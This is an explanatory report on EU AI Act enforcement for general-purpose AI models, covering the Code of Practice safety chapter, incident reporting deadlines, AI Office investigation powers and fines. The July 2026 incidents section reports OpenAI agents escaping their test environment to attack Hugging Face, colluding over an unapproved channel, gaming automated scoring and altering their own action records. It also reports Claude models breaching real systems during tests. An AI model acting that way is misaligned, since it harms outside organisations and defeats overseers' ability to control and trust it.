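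*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns Article 55 into ten commitments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects these developers to test and secure their models. Following the code helps a company show that it complies with the Act, but it isn't conclusive proof.

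### The four risks every signatory must treat

Companies that sign the chapter must always assess these risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: the model could make such weapons much easier to develop or use, or make an attack or accident much worse.
- Loss of control: people could lose the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- Cyber offence: the model could enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding software flaws automatically.
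- Harmful manipulation: the model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Developers must also look for other systemic risks. The code's examples include major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. For each risk they find, developers must write scenarios describing how the harm could happen.

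An AI-assisted attack can involve more than one of these risks. A criminal who uses a model to write attack software is engaging in cyber offence. If a model attacks a company nobody told it to attack, the attack may also involve loss of control.

### How a company decides whether a model is safe enough

A signatory starts with a safety framework, its general plan for managing systemic risks. In it, the company must estimate when it will have a model that reaches the next level of danger. The company must complete the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The company must review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that its models' risks are no longer acceptable.

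The company then evaluates the model. A low score may only mean that the test was poor, so evaluators must try to bring out everything the model can do. They need to be at least as good at this as the people who might misuse the model. They must also guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms because it has detected a test. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

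Where appropriate, the evaluators should also get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because it shows what the model could do if someone got around its protections. But the most dangerous version then runs in the test environment, so that environment has to be secure.

The company compares the results with risk tiers it has defined in advance to decide whether they are acceptable. A tier for cyber offence might begin when a model can break into well-defended networks without human help. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must also leave a safety margin, because its tests may have missed something or its safeguards may fail. If the risk is too high, it must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk and assessed the model again.

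Companies set these tiers themselves, so a company under commercial pressure could choose lenient ones. Fixed limits in the code would be stricter, but they could go out of date within months, and there is little agreement on where to set them. As a compromise, each company must justify its tiers to the AI Office.

The company gives its justification for releasing the model in a model report, which the AI Office must normally receive by the day of release. The report contains the evaluation results, a description of the safeguards and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples let officials check whether the company's summary matches what the model did. A company must generally update the reports for its most capable models every six months.

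### Security, outside evaluators and responsibility inside the company

The code's security measures mainly protect a model from theft or unauthorised access. At a minimum, they must withstand insiders and a group of about ten professional hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. Companies must encrypt unreleased models, keep a register of every copy and limit who can access them. The code also counts AI models as possible insiders, so companies must run them in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and have a security team that responds to alerts.

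A model is exempt from the security measures if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download. Stealing it would give an attacker little that isn't freely available.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model before release, unless it is about as safe as an earlier model that has already gone through the process, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. After release, the company must give a suitable number of outside researchers free access for further testing. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

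Signatories must also decide who inside the company is responsible for these risks. Under the code's model arrangement, a board committee oversees risk management, and the executive who monitors the risks does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets these rules and gives companies a checklist.

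### When a company must report an incident

The code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines. The deadlines start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start them.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
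| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the company is doing about it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that a company lacking some of this information must record what is missing and report what it knows. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must include an analysis of the root cause. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

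These deadlines don't specify how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* points out that the Act is not entirely clear on this either.

### Who signed and what happens to those who did not

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Euronews counted 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, so a few early signatories are no longer listed.

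xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter, accused the rest of the code of "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta, which refused to sign any of it, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". No major Chinese developer is on the list either, so DeepSeek and Moonshot are missing.

A company that refuses to sign the code of practice must still comply with Article 55, and must show the Commission that it does so through "alternative adequate means", such as its own safety procedures. This lets it choose how to comply, but it can't know in advance whether the Commission will accept its methods. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

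### The dispute over access to Mythos

In spring 2026 the Commission wanted to examine two companies' newest models but had no power to demand access. Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model after internal tests indicated that it could find exploitable software flaws on a large scale. Officials in Brussels had met Anthropic four or five times by 11 May without being offered access, according to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*.

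OpenAI, by contrast, had offered the Commission access to its latest model. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, called the offer proactive. He described the exchanges with Anthropic as good, but not at a stage "where we can speculate on potential access or not". The Commission did not disclose the offer's terms, including whether officials could run their own tests or would have to work on OpenAI's premises, so it is hard to judge how much more open OpenAI was in practice.

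Anthropic had a reason to limit access to Mythos. The code suggests restricting a dangerous model to vetted users at first. But this is a weak argument for denying the regulator access, since it needs to know what such a model can do.

### The Action Plan of 7 July 2026

The Commission responded to the new hacking abilities of AI with a plan for the whole EU. The European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced several projects:

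- A call for proposals will fund a European capacity to evaluate advanced models, which should be operational in 2027 and support the AI Office.
- The Commission and ENISA will write a "blueprint" on how European organisations can get access to advanced models for cybersecurity.
- ENISA and the Joint Research Centre will build a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity.
- A campaign will help the maintainers of important open-source software fix its flaws.
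- A competition will support new European AI tools for cybersecurity.

In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen promised the test platform by the end of 2026. In explaining the plan, she said that knowledge of a major software flaw can cost more than €1 million on the grey market, while an AI model may find one in minutes or hours for the price of computing power.

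The plan commits the Commission to this work but places no new legal duties on AI companies. For instance, it doesn't require Anthropic to share Mythos. The AI Office's right to inspect a model comes from the AI Act. The blueprint will be guidance, mainly to help banks, hospitals and public authorities use advanced models for defence. The plan also advises organisations to use existing AI tools to find and repair flaws in their software.

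Binding duties come from other laws. The NIS2 Directive covers security in critical sectors such as energy and transport, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act covers finance. The Cyber Resilience Act will require secure design for hardware and software products by the end of 2027.

Virkkunen said that advanced models "must be evaluated" before they go on the EU market. Developers carry out or commission these evaluations under Article 55. The law does not require them to wait for the AI Office to test or approve a model before release.

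### The incidents of July 2026

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The day after the Commission presented its plan, AI agents from OpenAI began the main part of an attack on Hugging Face. They were taking a test of their hacking skills and were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company never intended to release. Both models ran with weaker safeguards so that the test would show their full abilities.

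Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the sequence of events:

- 8 July: the main part of the attack begins, and it peaks between 11 and 13 July.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses a break-in without knowing who is responsible.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected.
- 19 July: one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raises an alert.
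- 20 July: OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents carried out the attack.
- 21 July: OpenAI publicly takes responsibility.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also reached accounts on other services. On 19 July, agents also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials.

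OpenAI shut down the prototype, tightened its controls and delayed the release of its Astra model. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states asked it to preserve documents.

METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study AI risks, investigated at OpenAI's request. Three of their researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity, including the agents' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages through a channel OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

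METR and Redwood found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, so that they could hide their cheating. OpenAI had said in July that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test, but the investigators found that they could already produce answers by cheating. Some agents also altered the records of their own actions.

OpenAI limited the outside investigation to events between 7 and 13 July, so the evidence on earlier warnings and on the break-in at OpenAI itself comes mostly from the company's own report.

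#### Anthropic and three other organisations

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest was in April.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment. In the most serious case, a model obtained login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

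The three models involved behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued its attack. Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility that it was on the real internet but then dismissed it. An internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped by itself. Anthropic was encouraged by this but warned that three isolated cases don't prove that newer models are safer.

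Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day the review began, and notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it had reached by the end of the month had not noticed the break-ins. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also lists organisational changes and a temporary halt in AI training. Anthropic said it was discussing an independent review with METR.

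The company considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what people intend. This is plausible for the models that believed they were in a simulation, but less so for Opus 4.7, which recognised that the system was real and carried on.

#### When the companies told Brussels

Officials quoted by Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said both companies informed the Commission before they went public. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on AI, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Both accounts can be true if the companies told the Commission privately but did not tell MEPs.

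If the code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches applied, OpenAI had until 25 July to send its first report and Anthropic had until 29 July. OpenAI's briefing came in time, because it went public on 21 July. Anthropic contacted Brussels before its announcement on 30 July, but if it did so that same day, its briefing was a day late. A briefing also may not contain everything a formal report requires.

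OpenAI filed a serious-incident report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required one. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that the company had to report this incident but might not have to report future ones. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

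By October, the AI Office was following up on the July incidents, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied to the incidents.

### Whether the duties prevent incidents or only record them

OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code, and Article 55 had applied for almost a year when their models broke into other organisations' systems. The duties alone were not enough to prevent the break-ins, but the AI Office couldn't yet enforce them, so the incidents are poor evidence of what enforcement can achieve.

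The case for prevention is stronger at OpenAI because the company had warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. These events look like near misses, which under the code are a reason for a company to reassess its safety framework. A serious review after either warning could have stopped the test before 8 July. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

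However, the code leaves it to the company to recognise a near miss and sets no deadline for the review. The company also does not have to report every near miss to the AI Office. Officials might therefore have heard nothing in June even if they had already had their full powers.

Anthropic said that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. The code requires sandboxes and "appropriate security measures" for evaluations, but it doesn't explicitly require a company to verify that a contractor's test environment is offline. Most of its detailed security rules are about keeping intruders away from the model, rather than protecting outsiders from it as was needed in July.

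The researchers who investigated the OpenAI case told Axios that security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. Article 55 covers risks that arise during development. Under the code, companies are supposed to look for misaligned behaviour and collusion between models, but the available tests may not detect them.

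One weakness of the reporting rules is that the deadlines start only when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident. Anthropic discovered in late July what a model had done in April. A company with poor monitoring can therefore overlook an incident for months and still meet the deadlines.

Even so, a record of one incident can help prevent the next. Anthropic found its three cases and suspended its tests because OpenAI had published what happened. Axios reported that Meta also later disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing. These disclosures were public, but the AI Office must treat the reports it receives under Article 55 as confidential, so a report made only to the office would not have warned Anthropic.

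METR wants AI companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results. The code requires a root-cause analysis after a serious incident, but the model's developer can write it alone.

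## How an investigation runs, from complaint to fine

A case against the developer of a general-purpose model can start with a tip from an employee and end, years later, with a fine of up to 3% of the company's worldwide turnover. Suppose a developer has an annual turnover of €10 billion and a model that poses systemic risk. A small European firm has built a coding assistant on the model and notices that the model readily writes working attack software, although the developer's documentation describes safeguards against this.

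### How the AI Office learns of a possible breach

Article 89 of the AI Act gives the small firm, as a downstream provider, a right to complain. The complaint must give the developer's point of contact, describe the facts and identify the rules at issue, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 89 Monitoring Actions* sets out. The firm must also explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

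A firm can't complain anonymously, which may deter one whose whole product depends on the developer it is complaining about. The Commission treats complaints as confidential, but if the case leads to formal charges, the developer's outside lawyers may see documents the firm sent in.

Two other reporting tools serve different people:

| Channel | Who can use it | What they can report | Anonymous? |
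|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream channel | Companies that build AI systems on another company's model | Breaches by the model's provider | No |
| Complaint Tool | Anyone | Breaches by providers or deployers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises | No |
| Whistleblower Tool | People with a professional connection to a provider of models, or of AI systems that the office supervises | Any breach of the AI Act | Yes |

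People can use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* to report that ChatGPT produces unmarked images, because ChatGPT is an AI system. But the tool excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of model providers. A photographer who believes a developer ignored an opt-out from data mining therefore has no dedicated channel, unless they also work with the developer or build products on its model. They can still write to the office, which can monitor model providers on its own initiative, but they have no formal right to complain under Article 89.

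#### Whistleblowers

The developer's employees may know much more than its customers. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* has a secure inbox where officials can ask follow-up questions without learning who the whistleblower is. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office confirms receipt within seven working days and decides within fourteen whether the matter is in its remit. It reports back on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

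The whistleblower tool opened before the law fully protected the people using it. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which forbids employers to retaliate, has automatically covered reports about breaches of the AI Act only since 2 August 2026. Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, argued in Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* that existing product safety rules might have protected some users before then.

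Many of the best-placed whistleblowers work in California, where an EU directive offers little help against an American employer. Anonymity is probably more useful to them than the directive's legal protection. Koch noted that American regulators likewise accept tips from people abroad whom they have limited power to protect.

#### Alerts and incident reports

The office can also act on serious-incident reports from developers and on qualified alerts from the Scientific Panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, which reproduces the law, says the panel can issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the criteria for systemic risk. The panel doesn't have to allege a breach, and it can use the second ground to flag a powerful model whose developer has not notified the Commission.

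### The request for information

The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff talk with a company about its practices. Wilson Sonsini reports that the office expects to continue these talks after 2 August, perhaps more intensively, and to use its formal powers if the talks don't resolve its concerns.

The first formal step is usually a request for information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the documentation the developer already had to prepare and any other information it needs to assess compliance. In the imagined case, it might ask for the results of the developer's cyber tests and for internal messages about the safeguards. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, the deadline and the possible fines. The developer's lawyers may answer, but the developer remains responsible if the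 answer is incomplete or misleading.

The AI Act sets no standard deadline for a reply. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed procedure, lets companies ask for more time if they give reasons before the deadline passes. The Commission must consider whether an extension would harm the investigation. The regulation also prevents some simple delaying tactics. For example, the Commission treats a file as not received if officials can't open it or it contains a virus.

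The Commission can fine a company just for refusing to answer, as *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) also reports. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the company was hiding a breach.

These powers began on 2 August 2026, but the implementing regulation entered into force only on 10 August, twenty days after its publication.

### Testing the model

Documents may not settle whether the model's safeguards work. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model, after consulting the AI Board, in either of these situations:

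- The information from the company is not enough to assess whether it complies.
- The model poses systemic risk and the office wants to investigate that risk, in particular after an alert from the panel.

The second ground does not require officials to suspect that the company has broken the law. For a model without systemic risk, officials must first try to get answers in writing.

#### What officials can see

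Most customers reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send it prompts and receive answers. Evaluators who had only this access would see the model with all its safeguards switched on. The implementing regulation allows much deeper access, if the purpose of the evaluation justifies it:

- Source code shows how the developer built the software around the model, including some of its safeguards.
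- Model weights let evaluators run the model themselves or retrain it to see what it can do without its refusals.
- The hosting infrastructure shows how well the developer protects the model from theft.
- Access to the system's state lets evaluators inspect and change what is happening inside it during a conversation.

The Commission can ask for "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and the regulation lets it ask for more than that. The Commission can also set a minimum speed for the access. Without one, a company could grant access that is too slow to be useful. At one prompt a minute, a test with 100,000 prompts would take more than two months.

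Officials can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what they do with the model. A developer that could read the test prompts might work out what the Commission suspected, or train the model to pass the tests. But logs help a company notice when someone steals or misuses its model, so switching them off creates a security risk, especially if outsiders have access to the weights. The regulation limits this power to what is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and reliable, so a developer could reasonably ask the Commission why a particular log must be switched off.

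#### Who does the testing

The Commission can appoint outside experts directly from the Scientific Panel, choose them from a standing list or hire them through public procurement. Before appointing an expert, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with an AI provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider, including the developer's rivals, over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier evaluations the expert did for the Commission. Experts must declare their interests and have adequate security for the information they receive.

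These criteria are sensible but hard to meet in such a small field, because the organisations with the most experience of advanced models have often worked with the companies that develop them. METR and Redwood Research, for example, investigated the attack on Hugging Face at OpenAI's request. Such work doesn't automatically disqualify an organisation, because the Commission only has to take it into account, but it does give a developer grounds to object.

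The developer can send the Commission reasoned objections to an expert. An objection justifies ending the appointment on its own only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the legal criteria. This standard makes it hard for a company to delay a test by challenging one evaluator after another.

### Changing or withdrawing the model

If the tests confirm the small firm's suspicion, Article 93 of the AI Act allows the Commission to ask the developer to comply with certain duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A restriction could mean offering the model only to vetted customers. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also aims to take back or disable what customers already have.

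Although the law calls these measures requests, a company that ignores one can be liable for a fine.

The article lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, on documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but not with Article 55, on systemic risk. To request safety improvements, the Commission has to use its power to reduce systemic risks, which it can do only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Officials can therefore ask a developer for a missing training summary without testing anything, but they usually need test results before they can ask for better cyber safeguards. The power to restrict or withdraw a model doesn't depend on such an evaluation, though the measure must be necessary and appropriate. The Commission can also fine a company for breaching Article 55.

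#### Settling the case with commitments

Before it requests measures, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer. The developer might offer to add a filter for attack software and give outside researchers regular access to check it. The Commission can make such commitments legally binding and end the case. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often change their behaviour in return for the investigation ending without a finding that they broke the law.

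A settlement suits a regulator with few staff because it can reduce a risk within months and spare both sides a court case. But the Commission doesn't rule on whether the company broke the law, so other developers learn less about what the law requires. Only providers of models with systemic risk can settle this way, and only by offering to reduce such a risk. If the developer breaks its promises, the Commission can reopen the case.

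#### Acting in an emergency

If waiting could cause serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach. These measures can include keeping the model off the market.

The power to order interim measures appears in the European Commission's implementing regulation but not in Articles 93 and 101 of the AI Act. A company could argue in court that the Commission may not give itself a new power through a regulation meant to set out procedure. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model and that the regulation only specifies how to do so urgently. No court has ruled on this yet.

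### From formal proceedings to a decision

The Commission needs to open formal proceedings only if it is considering a fine. Before then, it can request information, test the model and negotiate, so a company may be under close scrutiny for months without facing a formal case.

If the Commission still believes the developer broke the law, it sends the developer preliminary findings setting out the alleged breaches. The developer gets at least 21 days to reply in writing. The March 2026 draft allowed only 14, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), but the minimum rose during the consultation.

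The reply may not exceed 50 pages, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. The regulation also prescribes the margins and a font size of at least 12 points. It doesn't provide for an oral hearing. Three weeks is a short time to reply in a dispute over how a large model works, particularly if officials have spent a year preparing their case. The developer can ask for longer, but the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

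#### Access to the evidence

Once the developer has the preliminary findings, it can ask to see the Commission's file. It receives every document the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file without redactions, but they may not share what they read with the developer.

This arrangement protects companies such as the small firm in the example, whose complaint may contain details of its own product. It also puts the developer at a disadvantage, because the engineers who built the model are the most likely to find a mistake in the tests, but they may not see all the data. The outside experts can ask for a version that the developer may read, but they must do so within one week and show that it is indispensable to the defence.

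The developer and its advisers have no right to see internal documents of the Commission or the Scientific Panel. If the case began with an alert, they may never learn what the panel's members said to one another about the model. But the Commission can disclose such information when necessary to prove a breach.

#### Closing a case

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings with a formal decision. If a downstream provider's complaint started the proceedings, that provider has the right to comment before the decision. The Commission can reopen the case if the company gave it misleading information or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

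#### How long the Commission has

The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. The period starts again whenever the Commission takes a step in the investigation, such as requesting information or inviting the company to a structured dialogue. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time when a Commission decision is before the EU courts.

If the developer's breach ended on 1 March 2027 and the Commission did nothing, it would lose its power to fine on 1 March 2032. If it invited the developer to talks on 1 March 2031, it would have until 1 March 2036. Further steps could extend that deadline to 1 March 2037 at the latest. After a fine becomes final, the Commission has five years to collect it.

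### How large the fines can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for a model provider at 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It must also consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made, including under a code of practice.

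Breaches of the transparency rules for AI systems carry the same maximum, while prohibited practices carry a higher one. For the imagined developer and for a company with a turnover of €200 million, the limits are:

| Breach | Maximum in law | Turnover of €10 billion | Turnover of €200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties of model providers, or the transparency rules | 3% or €15 million | €300 million | €15 million |
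| Prohibited practices | 7% or €35 million | €700 million | €35 million |
| Misleading answers in a case about an AI system | 1% or €7.5 million | €100 million | €7.5 million |

The fixed amounts set the maximum fine for companies with a turnover below €500 million, the point at which 3% equals €15 million and 7% equals €35 million. For the smaller company in the table, €15 million is 7.5% of turnover and €35 million is 17.5%, so its maximum fine is higher relative to its size.

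In cases about AI systems, small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two amounts instead of the higher. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council extended this rule to "small mid-caps", which have outgrown that category but are not yet large. The extension does not cover prohibited practices. If the company with €200 million in turnover qualified as a small mid-cap, its maximum fine for a transparency breach would fall from €15 million to €6 million, but it could still be fined up to €35 million for a prohibited practice such as an undressing app.

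Article 101 does not lower the maximum fine for small companies. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could in theory be fined €15 million for breaching its duties as a model provider, but this is very unlikely because fines must be proportionate.

#### The 1% figure for withheld information

Under Article 101, a model provider that ignores a request for information or refuses access to a model faces the same maximum fine as one that breaches its main duties, 3% of turnover or €15 million. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion would therefore risk €300 million by refusing to answer. Christoph, writing in the online publication Lawfare, wrongly gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for these two offences, which would put the same developer's risk at €100 million.

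The lower figure probably comes from Article 99(5), which covers incorrect, incomplete or misleading information given to national authorities and the bodies that certify products. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists it separately from the fines for model providers. The Omnibus also applies it to misleading answers to the AI Office in cases about AI systems.

If the fine for withholding information were at most a third of the fine for the breach itself, a developer with a serious breach to hide might refuse to answer. Article 101 sets the same maximum for both, so a company has less to gain by refusing, although the Commission could still impose a smaller fine for the refusal than for the breach it concealed.

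### How cases about AI systems differ

If the case concerned ChatGPT instead of the model behind it, officials could visit OpenAI's office in Dublin, ask its representatives and employees for explanations, and record the answers. *Article 75a* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which the Omnibus added in July 2026, gives officials this power, but only for AI systems that the AI Office supervises. The articles on models let the Commission demand information and access, but do not include a specific power to interview staff or search premises.

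An older analysis, CMS's *Enforcement of the EU AI Act*, noted that the office lacked the investigative tools the Commission has under the DSA. The Omnibus gave the office most of these tools for AI systems, but not for models.

| | Case about a model | Case about an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Formal request with possible fines | Voluntary request, or a binding decision |
| Visits and interviews | No specific power | At business premises in the EU |
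| Binding commitments | To reduce a systemic risk | To comply with any relevant rule |
| Daily penalties | The law sets no rate | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Publication | No specific duty in Article 101 | The office must publish decisions on breaches and commitments |

A company may ignore a voluntary request, but any answer it gives must be correct. During an inspection, officials can copy records and seal rooms, and the police can help if someone obstructs the inspection. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but can't decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review whether the office's decision is legal.

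Daily penalties put pressure on a company to obey quickly. A company with a turnover of €10 billion takes in about €27 million a day, so it could owe almost €1.4 million for each day it refuses an inspection. The company with a turnover of €200 million could owe at most about €27,000 a day. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" for model providers too, but doesn't state when the Commission could impose them or how large they could be. The office can also make the operator of a non-compliant system pay the full cost of the investigation.

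Cases about prohibited practices follow the procedure for AI systems, because the bans apply to systems and their use. When a national authority is responsible instead of the AI Office, it investigates under its own country's procedures, but the same maximum fines apply.

Some companies could face both kinds of case at once. The office may use information from an inspection only for the purposes of the AI Act, but the wording doesn't limit that use to cases about systems. If inspectors looking into ChatGPT came across evidence about the model behind it, they could probably use that evidence in a case about the model too. A company that thought the office had staged the inspection to get such evidence would probably object in court.

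### What the Digital Services Act suggests about speed

Under the DSA, the Commission has been quick to open a case but much slower to impose a fine. The DSA's duties for the largest platforms started to apply in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first formal case, against X, on 18 December. It imposed its first DSA fine, €120 million, on X almost two years later, on 5 December 2025.

At the same pace, an AI Act case opened on 2 August 2026 would lead to a fine in July 2028. A single case is weak evidence, but several differences suggest that the AI Office will not be much faster. Christoph notes that the DSA team had more staff and years of experience in competition law to draw on. The first fine against X also concerned relatively simple matters such as the design of its blue checkmarks and its advertising database, while the Commission continued to investigate how X handled illegal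 content. The AI Office might likewise finish a case about a missing training summary long before one about whether cyber tests were adequate.

Settlements can be much quicker. In April 2024, the Commission opened a DSA case over a TikTok programme that rewarded users for watching videos. TikTok promised to withdraw the programme from the EU, and the Commission made the promise binding 105 days after the case began.

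Even an investigation without a fine can change how companies behave. Christoph argues that platforms took the DSA more seriously once the Commission started demanding information and publishing preliminary findings. The Commission can also react fast when harm is visible. It opened its DSA investigation into Grok in January 2026, weeks after the sexual images began to spread (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

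### Where a case can stall

The AI Act sets no deadline for completing an investigation of a model provider. The office can hold a structured dialogue before each request for information, access or measures, and none of these talks has a time limit. A company could use them to solve a problem quickly or to gain time. Christoph warned that if the first dialogues produced only vague assurances, developers would conclude that the office wanted to avoid confrontation.

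A shortage of evaluators could delay the next stage. The office struggles to recruit them, and the planned European evaluation capacity is expected to start work only in 2027. Until then, running several evaluations at once would probably overstretch the office and the outside experts.

Disputes over secrecy are likely to slow the later stages because, although each dispute is short, a large file may contain thousands of documents. A developer may claim that test results, source code and safety reports all contain business secrets, and other companies may do the same for documents they supplied. The Commission can require them to justify each claim and provide a redacted version. If they don't, it may treat the material as non-confidential. If it rejects a claim, the company has one week to object, and the Commission must then issue a reasoned decision and wait at least another week before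 disclosing the document.

Companies can also go to court, first to the EU's General Court and then, on points of law, to the Court of Justice. They can challenge binding decisions made before any fine, such as one demanding access to a model's weights. The court has unlimited jurisdiction over fines, which means it can cancel, reduce or increase them.

A court challenge does not automatically suspend the Commission's decision, so the developer would have to give access to its weights while the case was pending unless the judges ordered a suspension. To get one, the developer would need to show that the matter was urgent and that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. Disclosing a valuable secret can meet this test more easily than paying a fine, because a court can order the Commission to repay money but can't undo a disclosure to outside experts.

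## The AI Office's first actions, August to December 2026

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, 22 days after they took effect, when it sent formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. By 6 December it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, but the Commission had not announced any model evaluations, formal proceedings or fines under the AI Act.

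### The first requests for information

Mätzler gives the date as 24 August and says the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Virkkunen as saying the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week.

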